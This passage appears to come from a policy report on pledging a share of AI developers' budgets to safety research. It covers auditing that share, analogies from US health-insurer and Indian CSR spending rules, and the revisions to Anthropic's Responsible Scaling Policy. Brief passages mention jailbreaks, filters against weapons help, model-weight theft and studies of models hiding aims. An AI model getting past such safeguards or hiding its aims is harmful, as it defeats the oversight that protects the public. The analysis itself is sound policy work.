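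Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has come closest. Between 13 and 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The share was about 12% within the part of R&D that AI systems drive. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and points out that some safety research relies more on people than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The estimates cover only one week, and a large training run can raise the week's total and lower safety's share even if nobody cuts the safety budget.

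The company's filing for its stock market listing allows a rough conversion into dollars. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use. If the July week was typical and all of that $5.93 billion counts as R&D, safety received about $360 million worth of compute in six months. A third would have been nearly $2 billion. Both assumptions are doubtful ("internal use" can include routine office work, for example), but Anthropic would probably have to give safety five or six times as much compute as it does now to reach a third.

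This calculation excludes salaries. The filing does not disclose total spending on safety research and describes the returns on it as unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

Only partial information is available for the other developers. Zico Kolter testified that roughly 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but there is no total to compare that number with. Bengio and colleagues cited an estimate that 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety, but it covers the whole research field several years ago, and companies do not publish all their work.

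### What counts as safety research

Should a developer be able to count the cost of training a chatbot to follow instructions towards the third it spends on safety? A model that does what its user meant is less likely to do something harmful by accident. But it is also a much better product, and customers would pay for the improvement even if nobody had ever worried about AI risk.

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) looks at a related problem. The title refers to presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues statistically combined the scores of dozens of language models on common tests of knowledge and reasoning into one general capability score for each model. They then calculated how closely scores on each supposed safety test correlated with the capability score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order on both, and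 0 would mean no relation.

Several well-known tests, including ETHICS, which tests moral judgments, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, had a correlation of around 0.8 with capability. A developer could raise its scores on these by building a stronger model. Resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules) was not closely tied to capability. On a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models did worse because they knew more about weapons. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety research should aim at properties that do not improve automatically as models get stronger.

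As a rule for budgets, this is both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict because a project can be useful even if scores on its safety test correlate highly with general ability across models. The correlation means the test adds little information about safety beyond general ability, but a team might still make a model more truthful than others of equal ability. The rule is too lenient because a project aimed at an uncorrelated property can still produce a method that speeds up capability research. The models in the study are also old now, so someone would have to recalculate the correlations for current ones.

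What a spending pledge is really meant to buy is work that the company wouldn't have done for profit. But an auditor cannot observe what the company would have done otherwise, so a pledge needs categories, and categories invite relabelling. Suppose that Acme, the invented developer, spends $1 billion a year on AI R&D and already does the following work:

| Existing work at Acme | Cost ($ million) | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
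|---|---|---|---|
| Studying how models reach decisions and whether they hide aims | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Training chatbots to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| Making products reliable on unfamiliar inputs | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Reducing bias and serving more languages | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| **Total** | **335** | **90** | **335** |

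Under the broad definition, Acme already spends more than a third of its budget on safety and would not have to spend any more. This reading doesn't stretch the meaning of the *Science* paper, whose list includes predictable behaviour, bias and the values of different populations. Under the narrow definition, Acme spends 9% and would have to put another $243 million into safety. The narrow definition also has a drawback, because refusals and reliability protect people, and a developer that gets no credit for them might neglect them.

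The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to "transparent" safety research, whose results and code they must publish, with limited exceptions. Its researchers expect most projects to mix safety and capabilities, and doubt that a regulator could separate the two when the company knows far more about its own work. A developer could still use this share to improve its models, but it would pay the full cost and give the benefit to its rivals. Donating compute to outside safety non-profits would also count toward the minimum.

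If a safety team has to publish its code, the company will hesitate to let it experiment on the newest model with the production software, and research on an outdated copy may miss the problem. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve redactions case by case. It would also start the safety share at about 5% of compute, so that companies would do little harm even if they used it all for capabilities, and raise it towards 25% only if the policy seemed to be producing safety research.

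### How an outsider could audit a share

Governments already have to decide what counts as research, for statistics and for taxes. The OECD's Frascati Manual (2015), the standard guide for research statistics, defines R&D as work that increases the stock of knowledge or finds new uses for it, and that is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Routine testing doesn't qualify. Developing a test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen would therefore count as research, but running the finished test on each new model would not, however important the test is for safety.

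Tax authorities use similar ideas with more at stake. The UK tax authority looks for a project that tries to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty that a competent professional could not readily work out. The American research credit requires substantially all of the work (at least 80%, under the regulations) to be part of a process of experimentation for a new or improved product or process. If a whole project fails this test, the company may apply the test to a smaller part of it.

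These rules separate research from routine work, but not safety research from capabilities research. The American credit even requires a link to the company's products, so training a chatbot to follow instructions could easily qualify. An auditor could still borrow the 80% rule, under which a project would count in full if at least 80% of its cost served a listed safety purpose. Otherwise, the company would have to break the project into parts and apply the rule to each.

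With a definition in place, an audit could go like this.

1. **Fix the denominator.** The developer states what the third is a third of: all compute, salaries and data for AI R&D in a calendar year, say, including the large training runs. This can change the promise completely. Anthropic's 6% of R&D compute is only about 4% of all its compute. The AI Futures Project's 25% is a share of all compute, and because it would also reserve 70% for customers, only 5% would be left for capabilities. Safety would then get five-sixths of R&D compute.

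2. **Tag jobs and salaries.** Each computing job gets a label for its purpose before it runs, so that nobody can wait for the result and then decide it was safety research. Staff record how they divide their time. Mixed projects follow the 80% rule.

3. **Sample the tags.** An auditor can't read every job, but can draw a sample in which a job that cost ten times as much is ten times as likely to come up. Say the auditor draws 400 items that Acme tagged as safety and rejects 40. About 10% of the claimed spending is then wrong, give or take 3 percentage points, and a claimed share of 33% becomes 30%.

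4. **Check the logs.** The auditor adds up the chip-hours under every tag, together with idle time, and compares the total with what the data centres recorded. A large untagged block would mean that the denominator is too small. The auditor also needs to read code and talk to researchers, because a log records which chips ran and for how long, but the purpose comes from whoever wrote the label.

Developers do not yet keep the accounts this would require. Gan notes that Anthropic plans and assesses its compute as one pool, not workload by workload, and that its 6% figure rests on best-effort labels. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will embed independent evaluators who can monitor such figures. If they can check the labels as well as the totals, Anthropic could be the first developer with a safety share that outsiders have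 verified. Settling on a denominator and tagging jobs are ordinary accounting. The weak point is still the auditor's judgment about a job's purpose, because honest experts may disagree about it.

### What the extra money would buy

Even if audits confirmed that a developer really spent a third of its AI research budget on safety, progress on safety might increase by much less than the spending did. The first researchers on a problem usually take the most promising ideas, and later money goes to weaker ones.

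Gan's model shows what this could look like in numbers. In its starting case, a developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Half of its safety learning happens without any dedicated compute, for example from watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, *s*. Relative to the starting case, the speed of learning is:

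½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%)

Doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. R&D takes 55% of this developer's compute, so the one-third proposal would raise the share to 18.3% of all compute, or 3.7 times the starting amount. By the formula, learning then speeds up by 46%. Capability research falls from 50% to 36.7% of compute, and on Gan's assumptions the developer reaches the most advanced model in about 19.8 months instead of 18.

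That is a fairly good bargain if the formula is right, but nobody knows whether it is. Gan assumed the square root and the half-and-half split. He took his starting risk from the AI Futures Project's example, in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of losing control of it. In the model, a bigger safety budget paid for by customers, with more of it spent early, lowers that chance to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. These figures follow from his assumptions and are not forecasts.

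The model also includes a case in which spending a higher share on safety does harm. If safety research produces no useful knowledge, and each month at a given level of capability carries some risk, then moving compute out of capability research lengthens the dangerous period without making it any safer. This is an extreme assumption, but a large budget spent on useless work, or on existing work relabelled as safety, would come close to it.

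Money may not be the main constraint. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that critical research remains to be done, but cautions that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck to managing AI risks. A developer can pay for an excellent safeguard and then not use it. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the basic problems in time, which is one reason they also want rules that can halt development.

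### Counting staff when AI does the research

A developer could pledge a share of its researchers, such as a third, instead of a share of its budget. Headcounts are easy to understand, but they are becoming a poor measure of research effort as AI does more of the work. By Anthropic's measurements, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026 under human supervision, and about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

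Anthropic has also tried this on safety research, giving nine agents a problem and letting them propose ideas, run experiments and share results. In 800 hours of combined work, the agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The compute cost about $18,000. The test covered one problem with a clear score, and Anthropic, which sells the agents, ran the comparison. Still, a pledge measured in staff would count only the two researchers.

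A developer could also make the opposite mistake and meet the one-third target by running thousands of agents to produce safety papers that no one has time to read. If people have to check the agents' results, a shortage of qualified people may limit progress more than a shortage of compute. A sensible pledge would probably need minimums for both compute and qualified people.

Agents also make a safety share measured in dollars easier to inflate, because the developer sets the price of its own models. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. At that margin, a company that charged its safety team the customer price could report $100 million of safety spending on agent work that cost it about $15 million. Auditors could prevent this by valuing internal use at cost, or by counting chip-hours, adjusted for chip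 speed, instead of dollars.

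## Spending rules and result contracts outside AI

No major AI developer has yet worked under a spending rule with outside auditors, so nobody can observe how such a rule would affect safety. Economists have measured the effects of spending rules on American health insurers and large Indian companies, and a trial in Indian maternity care compared paying for good practice with paying for good results. Outsiders could check the figures in these settings far more easily than they can audit the share of an AI developer's spending that goes to safety today, so these cases give some idea of what would happen if that share could be reliably audited.

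### How an insurer can comply by spending more

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires US health insurers to spend a minimum share of their premiums on medical care and on improving its quality: 80% for policies sold to individuals and small employers, and 85% for policies sold to large employers. Insurers calculate the share they spend, called the medical loss ratio, separately for each state and market. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers. For example, if it collects $100 from individual customers and spends $79 on their care, it owes them $1.

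Congress put the rule under the heading "Bringing Down the Cost of Health Coverage". On this reasoning, an insurer that can keep only 20% of its premiums should charge less. But the rule caps the percentage an insurer can keep, not the dollar amount, so an insurer that collects more in premiums can keep more dollars.

Suppose an insurer collects $100 in premiums and pays $75 for care. Under the 80% rule, it has several ways to comply:

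| What the insurer does | Premiums | Care | Rebate | Left for administration and profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before the rule | $100 | $75 | none | $25 |
| Pays the rebate | $100 | $75 | $5 | $20 |
| Cuts premiums | $93.75 | $75 | none | $18.75 |
| Lets the cost of care rise | $100 | $80 | none | $20 |
| Lets both rise | $110 | $88 | none | $22 |

Congress wanted insurers to cut premiums, but that option leaves the insurer with the least money unless the lower price attracts new customers. If the insurer instead lets the cost of care rise to $80, it keeps the same $20 as it would after paying the rebate. It can also stop doing the work that holds claims to $75, such as bargaining with hospitals and checking bills. If that work costs $2, the insurer saves $2. It keeps even more if care and premiums both get more expensive and customers accept the increase.

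The general formula is short. If care costs *c* and the insurer must spend a share *k* of premiums on it, the most it can charge without owing a rebate is *c*/*k*. What remains after paying for care is then:

*c*/*k* − *c* = *c* × (1 − *k*)/*k*

At 80%, an insurer may keep a margin of up to 25 cents for every dollar it spends on care. If an insurer at the limit saves a dollar on care, the margin it may keep falls by 25 cents. Economists have studied the same problem since the 1960s in regulated utilities, which had reason to pad their costs because they earned a markup on them.

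### What happened to claims and premiums

Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, tested whether insurers behaved this way. They used the standardized financial reports that insurers filed from 2005 to 2013, spanning the six years before the rule took effect in 2011 and the first three years under it. Their data on the individual market cover 184 insurers, counting a company once for each state in which it operates.

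Cicala and colleagues compared how two groups of insurers changed after 2011, allowing for their different earlier trends. Insurers in the first group had an average ratio below the minimum from 2006 to 2010, so they had to change something. Those in the second group did not, because they were already above the minimum or were non-profits, which were exempt. This is a better test than comparing the two groups in a single year, because low-ratio insurers also tended to be larger and to face less competition.

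The affected insurers had been about 8 percentage points short of the minimum on average, and the rule raised their ratios by 7.3 points, almost entirely because they paid out more in claims. Claims per customer rose by about 7% relative to what past trends and the other insurers would predict, and the effect grew from 5% in 2011 to 11% in 2013. Before the rule, these insurers had paid about $1,645 a year per customer, so 7% is roughly $115. Premiums fell by an estimated 2.5%, which is too small to distinguish from no change. When Cicala and colleagues accounted for how far each insurer had been below the minimum, they found a drop in premiums in 2011, but it faded over the next two years.

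The effects were weaker among employers' policies. Claims rose by an estimated 2%, with a wide margin of error, partly because the data combined small and large employers, for which the rule set different minimums.

Compliance with the rule improved over time. Insurers paid rebates of more than $1 billion for 2011 and much less in later years, as their ratios rose. The share of individual customers in plans below 80% fell from 52% in 2010 to 30% in 2013. The federal agency in charge regularly cites the rebates and the higher ratios as evidence that the rule works, but these figures measure how insurers divided their premiums, not whether the rule achieved its purpose of lowering them. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it judged a spending rule by how many developers had reached a one-third safety share.

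The extra money was not necessarily wasted. An insurer's claims can rise because it bargains less hard with hospitals, or because it offers policies that cover more of patients' bills. The data could not separate the two. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase was "in all likelihood" lower costs for patients. So the study is good evidence that the rule failed to reduce premiums, but much weaker evidence that it made customers worse off.

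Other parts of the reform seem unlikely to explain the rise in claims, although some began at about the same time, including cover for customers' children up to the age of 26 and free preventive care. If these had brought the affected insurers many sick new customers, claims would have risen without any change in the insurers' effort. Cicala and colleagues calculated that even with 20% more customers, at the upper end of what their data allowed, the new customers would have had to cost 42% more than existing ones to explain the result. Young adults, however, are usually cheap to insure. The comparison measures only how the two groups diverged, so it can't detect an effect that the rule had on every insurer at once.

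Enforcement seems to have mattered a lot. Before 2010, 29 states had their own minimum ratios, half of them at 65% or lower. State officials typically reviewed an insurer's forecast of its costs when they approved its premiums, but did not later enforce the minimum against its actual spending. In states with a minimum of at least 75%, more than 40% of individual coverage in 2010 was in plans that missed it. The federal rule used actual spending and required a fixed payment for any shortfall. For an AI developer, the announced safety budget is comparable to the forecast and the usage logs to the actual spending. OpenAI's compute pledge had no agreed method for measuring the 20% and no penalty for missing it.

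### Why insurers relabelled so little

Spending on quality improvement counts towards the 80%, so an insurer could in principle have met the rule by relabelling administrative costs, for example by counting an administrator's salary as part of a programme to prevent hospital readmissions. The regulator anticipated this and listed the purposes that qualify, such as improving health outcomes, preventing readmissions and reducing medical errors.

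Cicala and colleagues found that insurers had little room for such moves. Spending on quality improvement was about 1% of premiums, so even doubling it would have closed only one point of an eight-point gap. Their main estimates include only the cost of health services, not quality improvement, so relabelled salaries cannot explain the 7% rise.

They also looked at the accounting adjustments insurers made between raw claims and the final reported figure. Among individual-market insurers that would otherwise have owed a rebate, the adjustments raised claims by 3.9%, compared with 1.4% among the rest. The extra 2.5% is worth about $2 to the insurer with $79 of claims, enough to escape its $1 rebate, but an insurer that starts at $72 would still owe one. Accounting adjustments can help a firm that just misses a threshold, but they could not have been the main way insurers in this industry met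 it.

AI developers would probably find it much easier than insurers to relabel spending. An insurer's claims are mostly bills from doctors and hospitals, who keep their own records of what they did and what they received. When a developer's safety team uses the developer's own chips, no one outside the company has a matching record. Safety research is also usually harder to tell from product work than an operation is from an advertisement.

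### The same arithmetic for a safety share

If safety must receive a third of a developer's research budget, every dollar booked as safety allows two dollars for capabilities. A developer at the limit that wants to spend another $200 million on capabilities must spend another $100 million on safety, which can go to any project the auditor accepts. The rule also doesn't reward efficiency. If a safety team finds a way to run its tests for half the price, the developer's safety share falls below a third, and it must fund other safety work or cut its other research. A serious team would have other useful projects ready, but a developer that cared only about the ratio might keep the expensive tests.

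The comparison fails because wasteful spending hurts a developer but not an insurer. Letting claims rise from $75 to $80 costs the insurer nothing, because it would otherwise owe the $5 as a rebate. A developer that has merely pledged a share owes no rebate, and giving chips to pointless safety research leaves it with fewer for products. It would rather relabel useful product work as safety research than waste chips.

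That could change if a law required developers to pay any shortfall to an outside research fund. A developer would then have to spend the money either way, so it would have good reason to spend it in-house on whatever counted as safety and most helped its own business. The payment would make the pledge harder to ignore, but it would also bring the developer closer to the insurer's position. Regulators would need a strict definition of safety research before adding such a penalty.

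### India's 2% rule and the firms above it

India's Companies Act of 2013 requires companies above certain sizes to spend at least 2% of their average net profits on corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning projects for the public good, such as schools or clinics. The rule took effect in April 2014 and applies, for example, to a company with a yearly net profit of 50 million rupees or a net worth of 5 billion rupees (then about $78 million). *Beyond disclosure*, a study of the law, puts its expected reach at more than 3,000 companies and about $2 billion of spending.

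The law fixes the amount but leaves companies broad discretion over how to spend it. Each company's board must set up a committee to write a CSR policy and plan the spending. The rule was also originally softer than the American one. Dharmapala and Khanna (2018), in *The impact of mandated corporate social responsibility*, describe it as "comply-or-explain", meaning a company could miss the 2% if it gave its reasons.

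Because the law applies only to companies above set thresholds of size or profit, Dharmapala and Khanna could use it as a natural experiment. They drew on Indian companies' financial statements and share prices, and collected detailed CSR figures by hand for a subset of large firms. They found that large firms that had been spending less than 2% increased their CSR activity once the law applied, while those that had been spending more than 2% cut back.

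The increase shows that even a soft rule can raise spending. The cuts are harder to explain, and Dharmapala and Khanna consider several possible reasons for what they call a "presumably unintended consequence". One plausible reason is that the law set an official standard for how much is enough. Before 2014, a company that gave 4% of its profits to social projects could present itself as generous. Afterwards, a shareholder could ask why it was giving twice what the law required, and its rivals could advertise that they met the national standard too. Some of the fall might have happened without the law, because a firm with unusually high spending in one year often returns to its usual level the next.

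A floor can therefore reduce total spending even if every firm complies. If ten companies each make $100 million in profit, and five give 1% while five give 4%, they give $25 million in total. If a 2% floor leads all ten to give 2%, the total falls to $20 million. If only two of the ten had been giving 4% and the rest 1%, the same floor would have raised the total from $16 million to $20 million. The result depends on how many firms already give more than the floor and how far they cut their giving.

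For AI developers, the main lesson is to avoid a low compromise figure. A floor of one-third would be far above the 6% of R&D compute that Anthropic estimates it spends, so Anthropic would have no surplus to cut. With a floor of 3%, Anthropic could halve its spending and still comply. Negotiators who wanted every developer to sign might well end up near 3%.

A rule against reducing the share from one year to the next would prevent such cuts, but it might also discourage developers from starting large, temporary safety projects, because they would have to maintain the higher share afterwards. Using an average over several years would soften this effect.

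The Indian rule also shows the risk of a strict definition. *Focus on Private Sector* (2015), a column on the website SciDev.Net, predicted a year after the law took effect that companies might drop existing schemes that also benefited them, because these did not count towards the 2%. A narrow definition of safety research carries the same risk for AI developers' work on refusals and reliability.

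### Paying clinics for good care or for good results

Spending rules leave open whether rewarding results would work better. Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2021), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, tested this in Indian maternity care, where they could observe and verify both what providers did and what happened to the mothers. They randomly assigned providers to different contracts. The input contract paid providers for following recommended practices, while the output contract paid them for good health outcomes, however achieved.

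One of the outcomes was postpartum haemorrhage, or heavy bleeding after birth, a leading cause of death among mothers. Mohanan and colleagues found that both contracts reduced it by comparable amounts, but the payments for outputs were four times as large as the payments for inputs.

Providers with different levels of qualification performed about equally well under the input contract, but those with advanced qualifications may have done better than the rest under the output contract. That difference would fit the theory that freedom to choose methods is most valuable to people who know enough to choose a good one, but the evidence for it is tentative.

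The trial comes close to the direct comparison that Coglianese and colleagues could not find for performance standards, although it concerned bonuses and not legal duties. It also complicates their advice. They expected a performance standard to do best where the result is easy to measure, but paying for a measurable result had no clear advantage in this trial. This is probably because doctors already know a good deal about preventing haemorrhage, so a contract that tells them what to do can work about as well as one that pays for results.

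The fourfold difference depends on the rates the researchers wrote into the contracts and leaves out the cost of checking, so it is not a general price for results. If an input contract pays a clinic $100 and an output contract pays $400, the input contract is cheaper overall unless checking the clinic's practices costs at least $300 more than counting its outcomes. A contract that pays for only some outcomes can also draw effort away from the others, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of teachers and test scores.

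The input contract paid for specific practices that medical experts had reason to recommend, which makes it the counterpart of a means standard rather than a spending pledge. The maternity result therefore supports asking AI developers to adopt particular safeguards that already work, but it is not evidence for pledging compute to problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

### When the result is too rare to count

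Haemorrhage is common enough to count, but luck still affects what a single clinic earns. Suppose 20 of every 100 mothers bleed heavily under ordinary care, and good care reduces this to 15. A clinic with 100 births a year that gives good care will still see 20 or more cases in about one year in nine, and one that changes nothing will see 15 or fewer in about one year in eight. A contract that pays for results therefore sometimes penalises the first clinic and rewards the second, although the errors mostly cancel out over many clinics and years.

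They do not cancel out for catastrophes. Suppose careful work halves the yearly chance that a developer's models cause a disaster, from 2% to 1%. A bonus for every year without a disaster would go to the careful developer in 99 years out of 100 and to the careless one in 98, so both would earn nearly the same amount. There are also too few major developers for the difference to show up in an average. Outcome commitments in AI therefore rely mostly on test results, whereas the clinics' payments depended on mothers' health.

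Luck also helps to explain why contracts for results can be expensive. A clinic that gives good care can still lose income in an unlucky year, so it may want higher pay before it accepts the risk. A developer that promises a conditional pause takes a similar risk, because it does not know when its model will cross the threshold, how long adequate safeguards will take to build, or what its rivals will have released by then. Nobody pays the developer extra for this, so it has a strong reason to protect itself with an exit clause.

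## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal

In September 2023 Anthropic made the best-known conditional promise to pause AI development. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI developer, the company would stop training or releasing more capable models if it did not yet have the safeguards they required. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research institute GovAI.

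In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Less than nine months later, it announced that it had reached one of the policy's most serious thresholds, at which the old wording could have required it to stop.

### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and matched them to what its models could do. ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023. ASL-3 would apply once a model could, for instance, help people create dangerous weapons. Its safeguards included stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run a copy. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

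The promise had four steps:

1. Anthropic tests its models for dangerous abilities, at first every three months.
2. It compares the results with a threshold and leaves a margin, so that no model crosses unnoticed between two rounds of tests.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic puts the next level's safeguards in place.
4. If those safeguards are not ready, it pauses.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause catastrophe unless the company's safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels".

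The policy had a narrow exit clause from the start. Williams and Freund report that in 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it.

### Why promise a pause that may never come

Holden Karnofsky helped devise this kind of policy in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic. In 2024 he wrote a report on such "if-then" commitments.

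An if-then promise places little burden on a developer until danger appears, as the Acme example showed, and this makes agreement easier. Someone who expects dangerous models in two years and someone who expects them in fifty can support the same promise, because they disagree only about when its condition will be met. Karnofsky hoped in 2023 that many more people would accept a conditional pause than an immediate one, and that governments could turn the consensus into law. But people who agree on the wording of a promise may still disagree about which safeguards are adequate, and they can postpone that argument until a model crosses the threshold.

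The best reason to promise a pause is that the promise rewards early work on safeguards. Suppose Acme, the invented developer, expects its next model to cross a threshold in 12 months and needs nine months to build the safeguards. If it starts now, it never has to pause. If it waits until the model crosses the threshold, it must pause for nine months, which costs $4.5 billion at $500 million of lost revenue a month. Acme's safety team can cite that figure in every budget meeting, an argument OpenAI's Superalignment team didn't have when it asked for chips each quarter.

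In *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky credits Anthropic's scaling policy with making the company's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The work involved much of the company. Researchers built filters to block dangerous conversations, engineers fitted them into the company's products, and other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions got blocked. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Karnofsky is an insider defending his own project, but his account is more credible because he also says he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

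### How the promise changed before 2026

Anthropic revised the policy three times before it removed the pause, and has revised it four times since.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaces preset tests with a duty to argue that a model is far from each threshold; defines safeguards more by result; allows six months between full assessments |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the threshold for AI research into two; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
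| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes theft by sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Removes the general promise to pause; adds safety roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 to 3.3 | April to May 2026 | Clarify that Anthropic may still pause; give an oversight body more say over external review; redefine thresholds |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold again; limits who sees the full Risk Reports |

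Version 2.0 was in some ways stricter than the original. Anthropic now had to show that a model was safely below a threshold, so an unclear result counted against it. But the company also widened the exit clause. According to Williams and Freund, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then press the US government to act.

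On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal and responded partly by lengthening the interval between tests so that staff would not have to rush. The longer interval may well have improved the tests, but the change also shows how much freedom a developer has when it sets its own rules, reports its own breaches and can then revise the rules.

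In version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it activated ASL-3 and had to meet that standard. The company argued, plausibly, that stopping the few employees capable of stealing a model would do little to reduce the risk from weapons, because the main danger was that large numbers of users would get past its filters.

Version 3.0 involved a similar coincidence. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the lower of its two AI research thresholds, the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it dropped that threshold and kept only the higher one. Little was probably lost in practice, because Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that covered much of what the lower threshold would have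 required.

### What version 3.0 removed and what it added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the safety measures the company plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Under the recommendations for the AI research threshold, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that even the best-resourced states could not cause a catastrophe by tricking or stealing its models.

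Anthropic added three things to make up for the lost promise. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". One goal, set in February, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people to break its filters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal specified a result, a deadline and a comparison, so it was much clearer than "adequate safeguards", though Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

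The second addition is a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify it. The reports also cover some models the company uses only internally. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body created to protect the company's public mission, must both approve the report.

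The third is external review, in which reviewers without a financial interest in Anthropic receive the full report, or nearly all of it, and publish their criticisms. The policy requires one only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed information readers would need to judge the risk. Since version 3.2, the Trust can also ask for a review.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The table compares them with its earlier promise, for a model that crosses the AI research threshold before strong safeguards exist.

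| What Anthropic knows about rivals | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that none is close | Pause | Delay until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that all those at or near the threshold can make strong safety arguments | Pause | Delay until it matches their safety |
| One is at or near the threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | No required delay |
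| It cannot tell how close or how careful they are | Pause | No required delay |

The last row probably matters most. Anthropic expects that it often "will not have enough information" to know which situation it is in, and version 3 allows it to continue under that uncertainty. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This states only an intention to consider a pause, and outsiders cannot check whether a company has considered one strongly enough.

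### The argument from competition

Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the promise is that the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

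Suppose Acme's models carry a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and those of two careless rivals carry 3% each, for a total of about 7%. If Acme pauses and the rivals carry on as before, the total falls to about 6%. The pause makes the world more dangerous only if it raises each rival's risk by more than half a percentage point. That could happen if money from Acme's former customers let the rivals move faster, or if the rivals had been copying Acme's safeguards and no longer had new ones to copy.

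A developer that pauses for two months can put its researchers and existing models to work on safety, but over a two-year pause it would lose many of its staff and customers. Karnofsky thought the old policy could have required a pause of the longer kind. Staff generally understood the next levels to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers, and he saw no way to achieve that within about two years except by halting development, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic also cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

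The argument is strong against an open-ended pause but weak against a short one. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Anthropic could have replaced its old promise with a commitment to a shorter pause, such as a 90-day halt after crossing a threshold, during which outsiders would examine its safeguards. Such a halt might end before the safeguards were good enough, but it would not require the company to stop competing.

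In addition, the old exit clause already dealt with careless rivals. Williams and Freund think that relying on it would have given Anthropic a reason to claim that its own models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. That is a fair point, but version 3.0 does not remove the temptation. Anthropic can still justify going ahead by comparing itself with rivals, although it now has to publish the comparison and get approval from the board and the Trust.

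A joint agreement to slow down would answer the argument more directly, because no careful developer would have to stop alone.

### Thresholds that are hard to measure

Anthropic's second reason is that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that a novice could make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

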